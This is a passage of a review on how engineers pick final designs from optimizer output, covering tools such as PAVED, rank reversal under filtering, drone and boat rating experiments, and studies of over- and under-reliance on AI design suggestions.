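For *PAVED*, Cibulski, Mitterhofer and colleagues (2020) worked with electric motor engineers for a year and a half on how to choose a final design from a Pareto front. Their main example was a 700-watt motor for a car's cooling fan. The engineers wanted a short, cheap motor with low power loss, low maximum current and little torque ripple (unevenness in its turning force). They allowed two magnet materials and either 12 or 20 magnets, and an optimizer returned 359 candidates.

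PAVED shows these candidates with *parallel coordinates*. Each objective is a vertical axis, and each motor is a line that crosses every axis at the motor's value. An engineer can read all five results for one motor, which a scatter plot doesn't allow, and can also see conflicts between neighbouring objectives. If the five brackets were drawn this way, with weight and bending on neighbouring axes and low values at the bottom of both, the lines for B and C would cross because B is lighter and C bends less. The lines for B and E wouldn't cross, because B is better on both.

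Individual designs become hard to follow when there are hundreds of lines, and it is difficult to see how two axes relate if they aren't next to each other. PAVED lets the user drag the axes into a different order. It doesn't flip them to put all the good values at the same end, so a small triangle marks the good end of each. If two lines cross between a cost axis and an efficiency axis, the cheaper motor would also be the more efficient one.

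The engineers chose mainly by elimination, setting one limit after another until few motors remained. PAVED therefore locks each filter to the good end of its axis, so that nobody can exclude the cheapest motors by accident. Three of the five engineers who tested it found this confusing at first, and one then agreed that he could think of no reason to move the locked end. However, the best scores in a large collection are often the least trustworthy, so an engineer may want to move it to exclude motors whose predicted loss is suspiciously low.

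To guard against filtering too strictly, an engineer can flag a favourite design, which stays visible even if a later filter excludes it. The optimizer also kept a separate Pareto front for each of the four combinations of magnet material and number. A motor with ferrite magnets therefore stayed in the collection even if a neodymium motor beat it on every objective, which would be useful if neodymium became hard to buy.

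The five engineers tried PAVED in one-hour sessions on data from one of their own projects. They liked it for making the final choice but still preferred scatter plots for looking at two objectives, because these show how the front bends. They turned down an offer to have the software highlight the next best motor, possibly because they knew the simulation could be wrong. They suggested additions, including warnings about critical filter settings.

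The motor engineers and three experts from another engineering field gave PAVED an average usability score of 89.4 out of 100, where 68 is typical. When asked whether they would use it often, the motor engineers averaged 9 out of 10 and the other three averaged 5.8. As with Dream Lens, nobody measured whether the chosen motors were better.

PAVED also has evidence of continued use, which few research tools have. Cibulski (2024) reports in *Visual Analysis for Multi-Attribute Choice* that four years later, engineers had started using it in their daily work on their own initiative. Cibulski also extended PAVED to parts that people must choose together, such as a motor and its gear. The newer version stacks one set of axes above the other and can merge two axes, for example to show the total cost. Choosing a gear highlights the compatible motors and greys out the others.

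Recent dashboards combine the same elements at a larger scale. *Mosaic Selections* (2025), a paper on keeping linked filters fast, includes one for 48,000 proteins designed by a generative model. The dashboard has menus, a scatter plot of two evaluation scores, histograms and a sortable table. The scatter plot's axes stay fixed when the user filters, so the remaining designs keep their positions.

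### Explaining what the collection contains

An engineer who is shown every design may still not understand what is possible. Garlan, Schmerl and colleagues learned this while building a tool for aircraft parts with an industrial partner (*Challenges in Creating Effective Automated Design Environments*, 2024). Their first prototype generated thousands of designs in advance and kept the Pareto front for mass, stiffness, cost and manufacturing time. The designer changed the weights on these four measures and saw one design at a time.

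This was much faster than the company's manual process, but designers had trouble seeing how a change in weights would affect the result. They couldn't easily tell whether a cheap aluminium part was possible at all, or how many similar designs existed. Many designs broke limits that the designers already had in mind. The designs also lacked realistic costs, because those had to come from suppliers' bids and no supplier will bid on thousands of parts.

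In the second prototype, the designer sets limits first, generates a smaller group of designs, studies them and then changes the limits. Orange cells mark combinations of requirements that no design can meet. Scatter plots compare pairs of qualities, and a *decision tree* shows which choices separate cheap parts from expensive ones. In one example, delivery time made the largest difference to cost, followed by flexibility and then whether the part was titanium. The tree gives useful thresholds, but it describes only the current group of designs, and a different group could produce a different tree.

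The team had used principal component analysis on software designs. This method finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. For aircraft parts, its summaries mostly showed relationships that the designers already knew, such as faster delivery costing more. The designers also knew things that the tool could not take into account, including which subcontractors had been reliable and where material prices might be heading.

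Garlan and colleagues don't compare the two prototypes in a controlled test, so their report can't show how much the second one improved decisions. Their explanation of why the first one failed is still useful, because many tools offer the same combination of a large precomputed set and a row of weight sliders.

### Grouping designs and showing a varied set

Clustering puts similar designs into groups so that the engineer can look at one from each. This shows how many different kinds of solution the collection contains and keeps near-copies from filling the screen. The groups depend on what the software compares. Grouping brackets by mass and deflection can put a solid plate and a lattice in the same group, and grouping them by shape can put a strong bracket with a weak one. The design shown from each group is usually a typical member, so the group's most unusual design, which may also be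 its best, stays hidden.

The MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best design in each cell of a grid, is another way to get variety. Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?*, tested whether people benefit from seeing the designs it picks. Users of their public web tool designed a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. An evolutionary algorithm worked on the same task, and users could edit cars or feed suggestions back to it. Three screens showed MAP-Elites selections, sorted by wheel speed, wheel size or body shape. A fourth showed cars picked at random from all those already tested.

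The researchers recorded 808 sessions, and in half of them the user only watched. In the other half, users who opened at least one screen of suggestions improved on the starting design by 373% on average, compared with 197% for those who opened none. But the users who opened suggestions also spent about 23 minutes on the task instead of 9, and longer sessions generally produced better cars. The suggestions may have held people's interest, or more interested people may have opened more screens.

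Users who worked with all the tools took more suggestions from each MAP-Elites screen than from the random one. Yet in a blind follow-up with 12 engineering students, five judged the random set better overall, four preferred the MAP-Elites set and three were undecided. One student deliberately chose poor cars to explore new ideas. Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites set helped the design process more than the random one, and they suggest a mixture may work best. An engineering dashboard could add a few random designs to the best from each group. These would also provide the random sample needed to check the scores.

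### A filter that changes the winner

Filtering can also cause rank reversal, as deleting A did in the earlier example with five brackets. Suppose the software has removed bracket E as dominated. With equal weights, B ranks first among A to D. The engineer then sets a deflection limit of 0.65 mm, which removes only A. If the dashboard rescales each objective over the remaining three brackets, B no longer ranks first.

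| Bracket | Score scaled over A to D (lower is better) | Score scaled over B to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | filtered out |
| B | 0.327 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.341 | 0.388 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.500 |

B drops from first place to a tie for last because it now has the worst deflection on the screen, which raises its rescaled deflection from 0.455 to 1. The deflections now span 0.25 mm instead of 0.55 mm, so the 0.15 mm difference between B and C is 60% of the scale instead of 27%. The mass difference between B and C grows much less, from 30% of the scale to 37.5%.

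With equal weights, the exchange rate was 91 g for each tenth of a millimetre before the filter and 160 g after it. When the dominated bracket E was still in the collection, deleting A raised the rate only to 114 g. The rate can therefore also depend on whether the software removes dominated designs before or after rescaling.

The new ranking also looks more secure than it should. B originally won at any weight on mass between 0.48 and 0.73, so it was only just ahead at equal weights. After rescaling, C wins between 0.39 and 0.62, so an engineer who changes the weights slightly to test the result will conclude that C is a robust choice.

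Rescaling makes sense if the engineer chooses the weights while looking at the three remaining brackets and means them to apply to those ranges. It is a mistake to carry over weights chosen for a wider range. A limit of 0.65 mm rules out larger deflections, but it is no reason to value reductions below that limit more highly.

A dashboard can prevent the reversal by storing the best and worst reference values when the engineer sets the weights, and using them even when filters hide some designs. With the original ranges, B keeps its score of 0.327 after A is hidden. For TOPSIS, the dashboard needs to store and reuse the ideal design, the worst design and the numbers used to remove the units. If the software must rescale, it can adjust the weights to preserve the exchange rate. Here it would raise the weight on mass from 0.50 to 0.64, and B would stay ahead.

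A fixed scale can still be the wrong one. With reference ranges of 0 to 1 kg and 0 to 1 mm, equal weights would treat 100 g as equivalent to a tenth of a millimetre, and B and C would tie. The dashboard should therefore show this trade-off rate next to the weights. PAVED avoids the problem by having no combined score, but the engineer must then make the comparison unaided.

### Testing a dashboard

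An engineer can check for rank reversal in a few minutes by loading brackets A to D, setting equal weights and hiding A. If C moves to the top, the software is rescaling. Similar small tests can show whether the dashboard lets people see and control what it removes.

To test how the software counts removals, the engineer can load all five brackets and set limits of 0.50 kg and 0.50 mm, which together rule out every one. A counter that assigns each bracket to the first limit it fails would show three removed by the mass limit and two by the deflection limit, or the reverse if the limits were set in the other order. A better counter would show that C and D fail only on mass, A and B only on deflection, and E on both. The count should start from everything the software generated. In Dream Lens, a counter that started at 1,242 would leave out the 93% of designs that the researchers had already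 removed.

Under the same limits, C is a near miss, only 50 g too heavy. An engineer who sees an empty screen learns that the requirements conflict, but one who sees C in grey can ask whether those 50 g matter. The answer depends on where the limit came from, and Garlan and colleagues note that their tool had no way to record which requirements were flexible. A label such as "legal limit" or "first guess" beside each filter would help.

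Undoing a filter should restore the designs it removed without clearing the other filters. Designs that the software removed automatically should be recoverable in the same way. *Intent Graph* (2026), a design for data-analysis software, calls this principle "no silent shrinking". Analysts can always see how much of the candidate set remains open, and they can inspect and reverse any narrowing that the software inferred.

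Finally, the engineer should be able to change the weights and see where the top-ranked design changes. For designs A to D, a slider that marked the switch from B to C at a weight of 0.48 would show that B only narrowly ranks first when the weights are equal.

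## How pictures, numbers and the number of options change the choice

An engineer can choose different parts from the same designs and scores depending on whether a dashboard opens with pictures or a table. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the designs fixed and changing only the display. Most of their experiments used students or volunteers and no more than 40 options, so they resemble choosing from a shortlist more than searching through thousands of designs.

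### Choosing a drone from pictures, data or both

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Zeda Xu, Nikolas Martelaro and Christopher McComb of Carnegie Mellon University used an online survey to ask people to choose among AI-generated drone designs. They recruited 29 student drone pilots and hobbyists and 127 students from a second-year engineering design course. Each person worked through three briefs, with 2, 8 and 16 drones to choose from. In one brief, a fire department wanted a drone that could hover for a long time over wildfires, carry at least 10 kg of cameras and sensors, and stay steady in a crosswind.

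For each brief, participants picked the best drone three times, first from renderings, then from performance data, and finally from both. The data consisted of a table and a radar chart, which plots each quantity along its own spoke. They covered hover time, maximum lift, cost, mass, speed, range and battery voltage.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if it had the best TOPSIS score, with equal weights on hover time, maximum thrust, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost. They called a drone conventional if its propellers were symmetrical around the body and in the same plane as the body. The percentages below pool all participants, apparently including four aerospace professionals.

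| Drones to choose from | Display | Picked the top-scoring drone | Picked a conventional shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pictures | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | Data | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | Both | 64% | 36% |
| 8 | Pictures | 1% | 82% |
| 8 | Data | 48% | 34% |
| 8 | Both | 30% | 44% |
| 16 | Pictures | 1% | 89% |
| 16 | Data | 41% | 11% |
| 16 | Both | 24% | 46% |

Data alone gave the most accurate choices for every brief. Pictures alone did much worse than guessing, which would have been right 50%, 12.5% and 6% of the time. People were therefore consistently preferring certain shapes that happened to score badly, rather than choosing at random. Among the eight drones, the one people chose most often from pictures was the most expensive. Among the sixteen, 16% of people picked a tidy-looking six-propeller drone that could hover for only one minute, the shortest time in the set. Once they saw the data, only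 one person in 160 chose it.

When people could see the pictures again alongside the data, many went back to conventional shapes, but mostly to ones that performed well. In the two-drone brief, 55 of the 155 people who had picked the odd-looking drone from its data dropped it. One student wrote of the design with the best numbers, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another trusted the data and suggested that the strange shape might have an advantage.

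The researchers reported the size of these differences as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Group | Comparison | 2 drones | 8 drones | 16 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Data better than pictures | 1.92 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Hobbyists | Data better than both | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.37 (not significant) |
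| Hobbyists | Both better than pictures | 0.78 | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.45 (not significant) |
| Students | Data better than pictures | 2.31 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Students | Data better than both | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Students | Both better than pictures | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

All nine of the students' comparisons were significant, but three of the hobbyists' nine missed the threshold, which the researchers had tightened to 0.017 because they made three comparisons per brief. With only 29 hobbyists, these three results are weak evidence that the effects were absent. For example, with 16 drones, the hobbyists' advantage for data alone over data and pictures together was larger than the students' significant one.

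### What counted as the right drone

The correct answer depended only on numbers, so using other information from the pictures, however useful, could only lower a participant's accuracy. Participants were instructed to consider factors that the AI might not have simulated, and the fire department had asked in its brief for steadiness in wind, which none of the figures measured. A participant who rejected a lopsided drone because it might be hard to control was following the instructions, but that choice was scored as an error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may have conveyed real information about stability or maintenance, though only a wind simulation or a flight test could show whether they did.

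All three top-scoring drones also had unconventional shapes. If a flat, symmetrical drone had scored best in one of the briefs, the same preference for conventional shapes could have made pictures look helpful. The experiment gives good evidence that renderings draw people toward conventional designs. Whether that makes their choices worse depends on how often the best design looks odd, and three briefs are too few to establish how often that happens.

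The equal weights matter more for some briefs than for others. In the two-drone brief, the correct drone was better on all four scored objectives, so it would rank first under any weights. In the other two briefs, putting more weight on cost can change the winner. If TOPSIS is applied to the published figures and the remaining weight is split equally among the other three objectives, the weight on cost would have to rise from 25% to about 52% with eight drones and about 44% with sixteen. In the sixteen-drone brief, the new winner would be the conventional six-propeller drone that people most often chose when they saw both pictures and data.

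Two of the four scored objectives, thrust and lift, are closely related, so lifting power received close to half of the total scoring weight. Participants never saw the thrust figures. A participant who cared equally about hover time, lift and cost therefore had different priorities from those used in the scoring.

These details change how bad the switches back to conventional drones look. In the two-drone brief, the conventional drone hovered for 212 seconds instead of 429, lifted 27 kg instead of 50, and cost $187 more. That choice would make sense only if the picture showed a serious flaw in the other drone. In the sixteen-drone brief, the popular conventional drone hovered for 194 seconds instead of 238 and lifted 154 kg instead of 241, but it cost $806 instead of $1,584, which many customers would consider a good trade.

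The order of the displays may also have affected the results. The researchers varied the order of the briefs for the students and found no significant effect, but they describe the displays in only one order: pictures, data, both. People had therefore already seen the renderings when they chose from data alone, and some may have remembered which drone was which. Practice could explain part of the improvement from pictures to data, but it can't easily explain why accuracy fell when people saw both, though being asked the same question a third time may have encouraged them to change their answers. A cleaner test would give each person only one display, or vary the order.

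### The number of options and the pull of the middle

When people saw only data, accuracy fell from 97% with two drones to 48% with eight and 41% with sixteen. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger sets overwhelmed people, citing research that puts the limit of working memory at about four to seven items. But each set size came with a different brief and different drones. The two-drone choice was easy because one drone was clearly better, while the larger sets involved trade-offs. Accuracy also fell only slightly between eight and sixteen drones, even though guessing would have been right half as often. To isolate the effect of number, researchers would have to keep the brief and the best drone the same and vary only the number of other drones.

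Which other options are on the screen can matter as much as how many there are. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) tested whether people favour designs near the middle of a set. The 50 participants were aged 18 to 35, and 60% had some design training. Each person viewed 16 grids of eight randomly positioned posters and picked the poster they liked most in each. In a separate task, they picked the poster that best represented each grid. The researchers made the posters by hand to imitate the output of an image generator, and ordered them on a scale from very plain to very busy.

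When asked which poster they liked, people chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time in grids that covered the whole range and 34% of the time in grids of similar posters. Random guessing would give 25%. When asked which was most representative, they chose a middle poster 66% of the time in the full-range grids and 38% in the similar ones. Both differences were statistically significant, and Chen and Jiao conclude that more varied sets make people more likely to choose the middle options.

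The counting method could explain this difference. Each grid of similar posters had four posters at the middle position, but only two of them counted as middle choices. If people liked the two uncounted posters as much as the counted ones, the true share for the middle was about 68%, higher than the 56% in the varied grids. The comparison therefore doesn't show that variety strengthens the preference for the middle.

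The 56% is still well above chance, but people may like moderately busy posters, whatever surrounds them. Chen and Jiao also mention the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. An experiment could separate these explanations by placing the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another.

An engineer can try the same test on a Pareto front. Bracket B is in the middle when the screen shows A, B and C, and bracket C is in the middle when it shows B, C and D. Someone who picks B from the first set and C from the second has reversed their preference between the two, even though neither bracket's mass or deflection changed. A filter could cause this reversal even if the dashboard never recalculates a score. None of these experiments tested engineers for it, so how often it happens in design work is unknown.

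### Knowing that a computer made the design

All the participants in the drone experiment knew that an AI system had produced the drones, so the experiment can't show whether this knowledge affected their choices. In *Human Validation of Computer vs Human Generated Design Sketches*, Lopez, Miller and Tucker (2018) varied what people knew, using much simpler designs. They took 50 boat sketches that people had drawn in Google's game *Quick, Draw!*, which allows 20 seconds per drawing. They added 50 sketches by a neural network trained on 132,270 such drawings.

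The researchers recruited 983 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 619 who spent enough time on the instructions and passed an attention check. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how well a few boats would float and how well they would move when pushed. Four boats had no labels, and four others had labels saying whether a person or a computer had drawn them.

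| Question | Computer, no label | Computer, labelled | Person, no label | Person, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it float? | 5.13 | 4.99 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Will it move well? | 5.03 | 4.97 | 4.34 | 4.13 |

People rated the computer's boats higher than the human boats, with or without labels. By the study's threshold of 0.01, labels made no significant difference to the ratings of the computer's boats, but the ratings of human boats fell significantly. People couldn't tell who had drawn the boats. Their guesses were right 49.8% of the time, and 78% of all guesses were "human".

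People always saw the labelled boats last, so they may have become harsher as they went along. That would probably have lowered the ratings of both kinds of boat by similar amounts. Ratings fell by about 0.15 points more for human boats than for computer boats on each question, so the "human" label may have lowered them slightly. The study doesn't report a statistical test of that difference. The ratings show no sign of prejudice against computer-made designs.

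Nobody tested whether any of the boats would float, so the ratings measure appearance. A network trained on many thousands of boats may tend to draw typical ones, and people may have rated them highly for that reason. If so, the results fit the drone experiment, where the system's unusual shapes lost support when people saw them. An engineer's reaction to a generated part may therefore depend more on how strange it looks than on who or what designed it.

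### Comparing charts

Engineers who decide to look at data still have to choose a chart. *Graphical Support Adapted to Designers for the Selection of an Optimal Solution* (Abi Akle, Minel and Yannou, 2015) compared a table with coloured cells, parallel coordinates and a radar chart. The 30 participants were researchers from fields such as mechanical engineering and computing. They chose among 40 real cars with 18 listed properties to meet a given need, such as a small car that would still hold a family of five. Each person used all three charts, in varying order.

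The researchers scored each choice on the five properties named in the task, with 1 for the best car available. The average was 0.89 for both the table and parallel coordinates, and 0.86 for the radar chart. Neither the scores nor the time taken differed significantly between the three formats. The radar chart required more visual effort (68 out of 100, against 54 for parallel coordinates and 53 for the table), caused more stress and was the least popular.

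Abi Akle and colleagues recommend parallel coordinates because people explored more with them, sorting or filtering about ten times, compared with about four times with each of the other displays. But the extra actions didn't lead to better cars. Some of the difference in activity probably came from the controls, since users could drag directly on the parallel axes but had to fill in a form to filter the radar chart.

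In other comparisons, too, the type of chart mostly had little effect on accuracy. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2018) compared parallel coordinates, a grid of scatter plots and a table by having people use them to choose holiday packages. The three performed similarly on most measures, though people decided faster with the table. The researchers judged each choice partly by how well it matched the person's own stated preferences, which avoids the main problem with the drone scores.

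*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared parallel coordinates, grids of scatter plots, heat maps (tables that use colour to show values) and radar charts. None was clearly more accurate, but heat maps were faster. Dy explains in *Improving Design Decisions through Data Visualisations* that participants were deciding on behalf of someone else, which gave the researchers a basis for judging the answers. People who used charts often performed better, and there seemed to be a limit to how many quantities a person considered.

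This experiment's evidence on the number of options is less settled. In one version of the abstract, Dy and colleagues report that accuracy improved when people saw fewer options and considered fewer quantities. In the other, they call the evidence on chart complexity mixed and don't mention an improvement from showing fewer options.

*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* found that parallel coordinates helped people understand the trade-offs between objectives better than a plain table did. The study assumed that better understanding leads to more sensible decisions, but the car and holiday experiments suggest that it may not.

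Letting people move sliders and see a trade-off diagram change has a more complicated effect. In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues gave 142 people from various academic backgrounds nine decisions about how much waste to release into a lake. The problems had one to three objectives and one to three sliders. Half the experimental conditions used an interactive diagram, and the other half used six fixed examples.

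The researchers scored each choice by the share of randomly generated strategies that were farther from the Pareto front, so a random choice would score 0.5 on average. People scored higher with the interactive diagram than with fixed examples on two problems with one objective (0.89 against 0.81, and 0.91 against 0.84) and on one with two objectives (0.74 against 0.55). On a problem with three objectives and two sliders, they scored lower with the interactive diagram (0.43 against 0.57), slightly worse than random choice would have. On the hardest problem, there was no significant difference.

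The interactive diagram also changed which trade-off people chose. In the two-objective problems, people who used it favoured water quality more often and tended to settle on similar strategies. People shown fixed examples made more varied choices, perhaps because some copied an example.

In some conditions, Oprean and colleagues replaced the story about the lake with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". People who had the story answered 59% of questions about the system correctly, compared with 28% for those with neutral labels. But on the two single-objective problems where the labels made a significant difference, people with the story scored lower, at 0.78 and 0.82 compared with 0.92 and 0.93. Economic benefit was the only objective in those problems. Some participants may have protected the lake anyway, which would have been scored as a mistake, much as concerns about wind were in the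 drone scoring. The paper recommends adding context to improve decisions, but its scores on these problems don't support that.

### From students to engineers with thousands of designs

Pictures could improve an experienced engineer's choice, because the engineer may notice problems a student would miss, such as a rod that will vibrate or a propeller that will disturb the air around another one. Experience could also strengthen the preference for familiar shapes. The hobbyists knew more about drones than most students and still showed much the same pattern, but flying drones is different from being responsible for a product. The four aerospace professionals were too few to settle the question. A study would need about 90 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the students' difference between seeing data alone and seeing data with pictures (*d* = 0.30) at the usual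 0.05 threshold.

The small sets are a reasonable model of the shortlist stage. But with thousands of designs, an engineer never examines most of them, so the opening screen matters more than it did in these experiments. A dashboard that starts with a gallery could lead an engineer to discard an odd but excellent design before seeing its data. In the sixteen-drone brief, one person in 160 picked the top-scoring drone from its picture. Real engineers would usually keep several designs, which should reduce the loss, but nobody in the drone experiment built a shortlist.

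### Choosing what to show, and when

The drone results support making the first shortlist from data alone, if the scores have passed a high-fidelity check. But showing data first isn't enough protection. Participants saw data alone just before they saw data and pictures together, and their accuracy still fell when the pictures returned. The dashboard should save the shortlist made from data and keep those designs visible after the pictures appear. Saving the list makes any later change easy to see, but whether it improves the final choice is untested.

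If a picture makes the engineer want to drop a design, the engineer can write down the reason and check it. If the reason is "it looks unstable in wind", the engineer can run a crosswind simulation and turn the result into a new score or constraint. "It looks odd" can't be simulated, but it may still matter if customers will see the part. This procedure would keep the useful information in a picture and expose some of the bias. Both this procedure and Xu and colleagues' suggestion to let users switch renderings on and off are reasonable guesses that have no experiment behind them.

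A table with coloured cells is a sensible default for showing the data. In several experiments, people were as accurate with it as with the other charts, and often faster. Scatter plots and parallel coordinates are still useful for questions about the shape of the front or conflicts between objectives. Radar charts are the hardest to justify, because people found them tiring and were no more accurate with them. For problems with three or more objectives, a few worked examples beside the sliders might help people who would otherwise move them aimlessly, but the evidence for this comes from one problem in one experiment.

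Showing only a few designs at once is plausible but poorly tested, and it gives more influence to the software that chooses them. An engineer who works this way can compare the favourite again alongside different designs, including some from the ends of the front. If the favourite changes, the engineer can use the exchange rate between mass and deflection to decide. Hiding whether a person or a computer made each design has even less support, since the only evidence comes from quick drawings of boats.

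## When engineers follow or override the tool's suggestion

Many tools also recommend a design. Engineers can follow a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) or ignore a right one (under-reliance). Reducing one mistake can increase the other, since a warning that makes engineers doubt bad suggestions may also make them doubt good ones.

### Choosing between two jet engine brackets

Nandy and colleagues tested when people follow or override a tool's suggestion, using brackets from the General Electric contest. Their 90 participants were nearly all engineering students, and each had taken at least one course in structural mechanics. On each of 30 screens, participants saw two brackets and a suggestion, and picked the bracket they thought was better. Thirty-three people compared brackets on mass and maximum displacement in 2021. Another 57 did so in 2023 with manufacturing time as a third objective,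 and about half of those 57 also saw an example meant to explain the suggestion.

The researchers based the suggestions on their non-dominated sorting of the contest brackets, not on a trained model, and counted the bracket from the earlier set as better. In the 21 pairs with a better bracket, the software suggested it 15 times (71%) and the worse one 6 times. In the other 9 pairs, both brackets came from the same set, and the suggestion was arbitrary. Participants knew that suggestions could be wrong. After four practice pairs, they learned how many they had got right, but not which ones.

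| Median participant | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Chose the better bracket when the suggestion was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the suggestion was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Followed the suggestion when the brackets tied | 78% | 45% | 44% |
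| Estimated accuracy of the suggestions | 70% | 70% | 60% |

With two objectives, participants rejected about a quarter of the right suggestions and followed about a sixth of the wrong ones. Nandy and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions when they used a statistical model that allowed for some pairs being harder than others. Each participant saw only six wrong suggestions, so a single pair could change their accuracy on those from 67% to 83%. The figures are therefore weak evidence that participants were better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice.

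### Ignoring advice and still beating it

A participant who always chose the better bracket would have followed 71% of the suggestions, so Nandy and colleagues interpret follow rates of 57% and 62% as under-reliance. But people who ignored the suggestions would have had similar rates. Someone who is right 76% of the time without looking at the suggestion will agree with it in 76% of the pairs where it is right and 24% of those where it is wrong, or 61% overall.

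Ignoring the suggestions may also have been sensible. Suppose that a person is right 76% of the time, the tool is right 71% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 89% of the time. When they disagree, the person is right 56% of the time, so a person who can't tell which suggestions are bad does best by overruling the tool at every disagreement. The tool is still useful because the disagreements show which pairs most need a high-fidelity check. In this example, those are 39% of all pairs.

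The experiments had no group that chose without suggestions, so the 76% may already reflect some help from them. One of the most accurate participants had a rule for comparing weight with deflection and turned to the suggestion when the brackets were too similar to decide between. Participants estimated the tool's overall accuracy well, but knowing that a tool is right 70% of the time isn't enough to tell which of its suggestions are wrong.

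### Following a suggestion that has no basis

In the two-objective experiment, participants followed the suggestion most often when it contained no information. In nine pairs, the brackets were tied, so choosing between them was purely a trade-off decision and the suggestion was arbitrary. The median participant followed it in seven of the nine. If an engineering tool had the same effect, it would settle a decision that was supposed to be left to the engineer.

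Some of the suggested brackets may also have been more popular regardless of the suggestion. This could have affected the result because every participant apparently saw the same bracket suggested in a given pair. But even if everyone had the same favourite in every pair, a random suggestion would match at least seven of the nine favourites only 9% of the time. Popularity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nine pairs are too few to rule it out.

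The results also suggest that participants did not simply use the suggestion as a tie-breaker. When the two brackets had almost identical mass and displacement, only about half of the participants followed the suggestion. Agreement was much higher when the differences were large. Nandy and colleagues infer that people deferred when the trade-off was hard to assess. This is plausible, but large differences also give people more reason to prefer one bracket regardless of the suggestion.

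With three objectives, the effect disappeared, and the median participant followed about four of nine arbitrary suggestions. Many participants described ranking the objectives by importance, which would have given them their own way to decide. But this second experiment also used different people and different pairs, two years later, so it doesn't show that adding an objective protects engineers from arbitrary advice.

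### How many of the errors were errors

The scoring treats the bracket from the earlier set as better, but that bracket doesn't necessarily dominate the other one. In the earlier example, E is 0.30 kg heavier than A but bends 0.20 mm less, and it falls into a later set only because of B and C. If A and E are the only choices, an engineer who would accept more than 150 g of added mass for each tenth of a millimetre less bending should choose E.

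Nandy and colleagues used pairs at least four sets apart, which makes such cases rarer but doesn't exclude them. Participants were less likely to follow the suggestion when the supposedly better bracket was lighter but bent more. With three objectives, they often rejected a suggested bracket that was lighter and quicker to print but less stiff. The researchers describe the objectives as equally weighted, but participants who put stiffness first had a good reason, since the part has to support a jet engine.

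Other participants used information that the ranking left out, such as how stress was distributed through the bracket. Some of them may have been right, but the scoring counted any departure from the ranking as a mistake, as did the scoring in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy sometimes reflected different priorities rather than poor judgement.

The researchers tested whether near-ties had distorted the results by treating brackets within 1% or 5% of a front as part of it. People still followed fewer suggestions than the researchers expected in both experiments. With two objectives, people followed arbitrary suggestions more than half the time, though by a smaller margin with the 5% threshold. With three objectives, the result for ties depended on the threshold.

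This check doesn't address differences in priorities. A better check would start with the pairs in which one bracket dominates the other, because choosing the dominated bracket is a mistake under any positive weights. For the remaining pairs, researchers could find the exchange rate between objectives that fits most of a participant's choices, and count as mistakes only the choices that contradict it. Until then, the experiments give an upper estimate of how often people rejected advice that was good by the stated objectives.

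### Confidence and the tool's track record

Engineers should rely on a tool more when it is better at the task than they are. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) examined how closely 100 mechanical engineering students did this. For each of 30 trusses (frameworks of bars), a student chose a change to improve the strength-to-weight ratio, saw an AI suggestion, and then accepted it or made a different change. For the first 20 trusses, the AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

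Students gained five points for a helpful move and lost five for a harmful one. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, averaged −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, so only about a third of those moves were helpful. The students with the 80% tool should therefore have nearly always followed it, unlike the bracket participants.

Students' skill was almost unrelated to how much they relied on the tool (a correlation of −0.03 with the good tool and −0.04 with the poor one). With the poor tool, less self-confident students generally relied on it more, and more skilled students tended to finish with higher scores (a correlation of 0.33). With the good tool, neither confidence nor skill was significantly related to reliance or to the final score.

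Chong and colleagues also conclude that the students were overconfident, but they overstate the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, they report average self-confidence of 0.39 to 0.49 and competence of 0.17 to 0.18. But a competence score of −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 converts to 0.32, which shrinks the gap by about half. The comparison is also doubtful because 0.5 on the confidence scale meant only that a student felt neither good nor bad at designing trusses.

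Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarizes the main study based on the same experiment. Poor advice changed students' confidence in the AI, but good advice didn't. When the tool's accuracy changed after 20 problems, students lost confidence in themselves, whether accuracy rose or fell. They also drew faulty conclusions from feedback, perhaps partly because students who rejected a suggestion learned whether their own move had worked but not whether the suggested one would have.

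In a related chess study, bad advice lowered people's self-confidence, which drove whether they accepted the next suggestion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's failures and then keep relying on it. A tool that displays its confidence might add to the problem. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's self-confidence drifts toward the confidence an AI expresses, as it does toward the confidence of others in a group.

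### When the tool proposes designs

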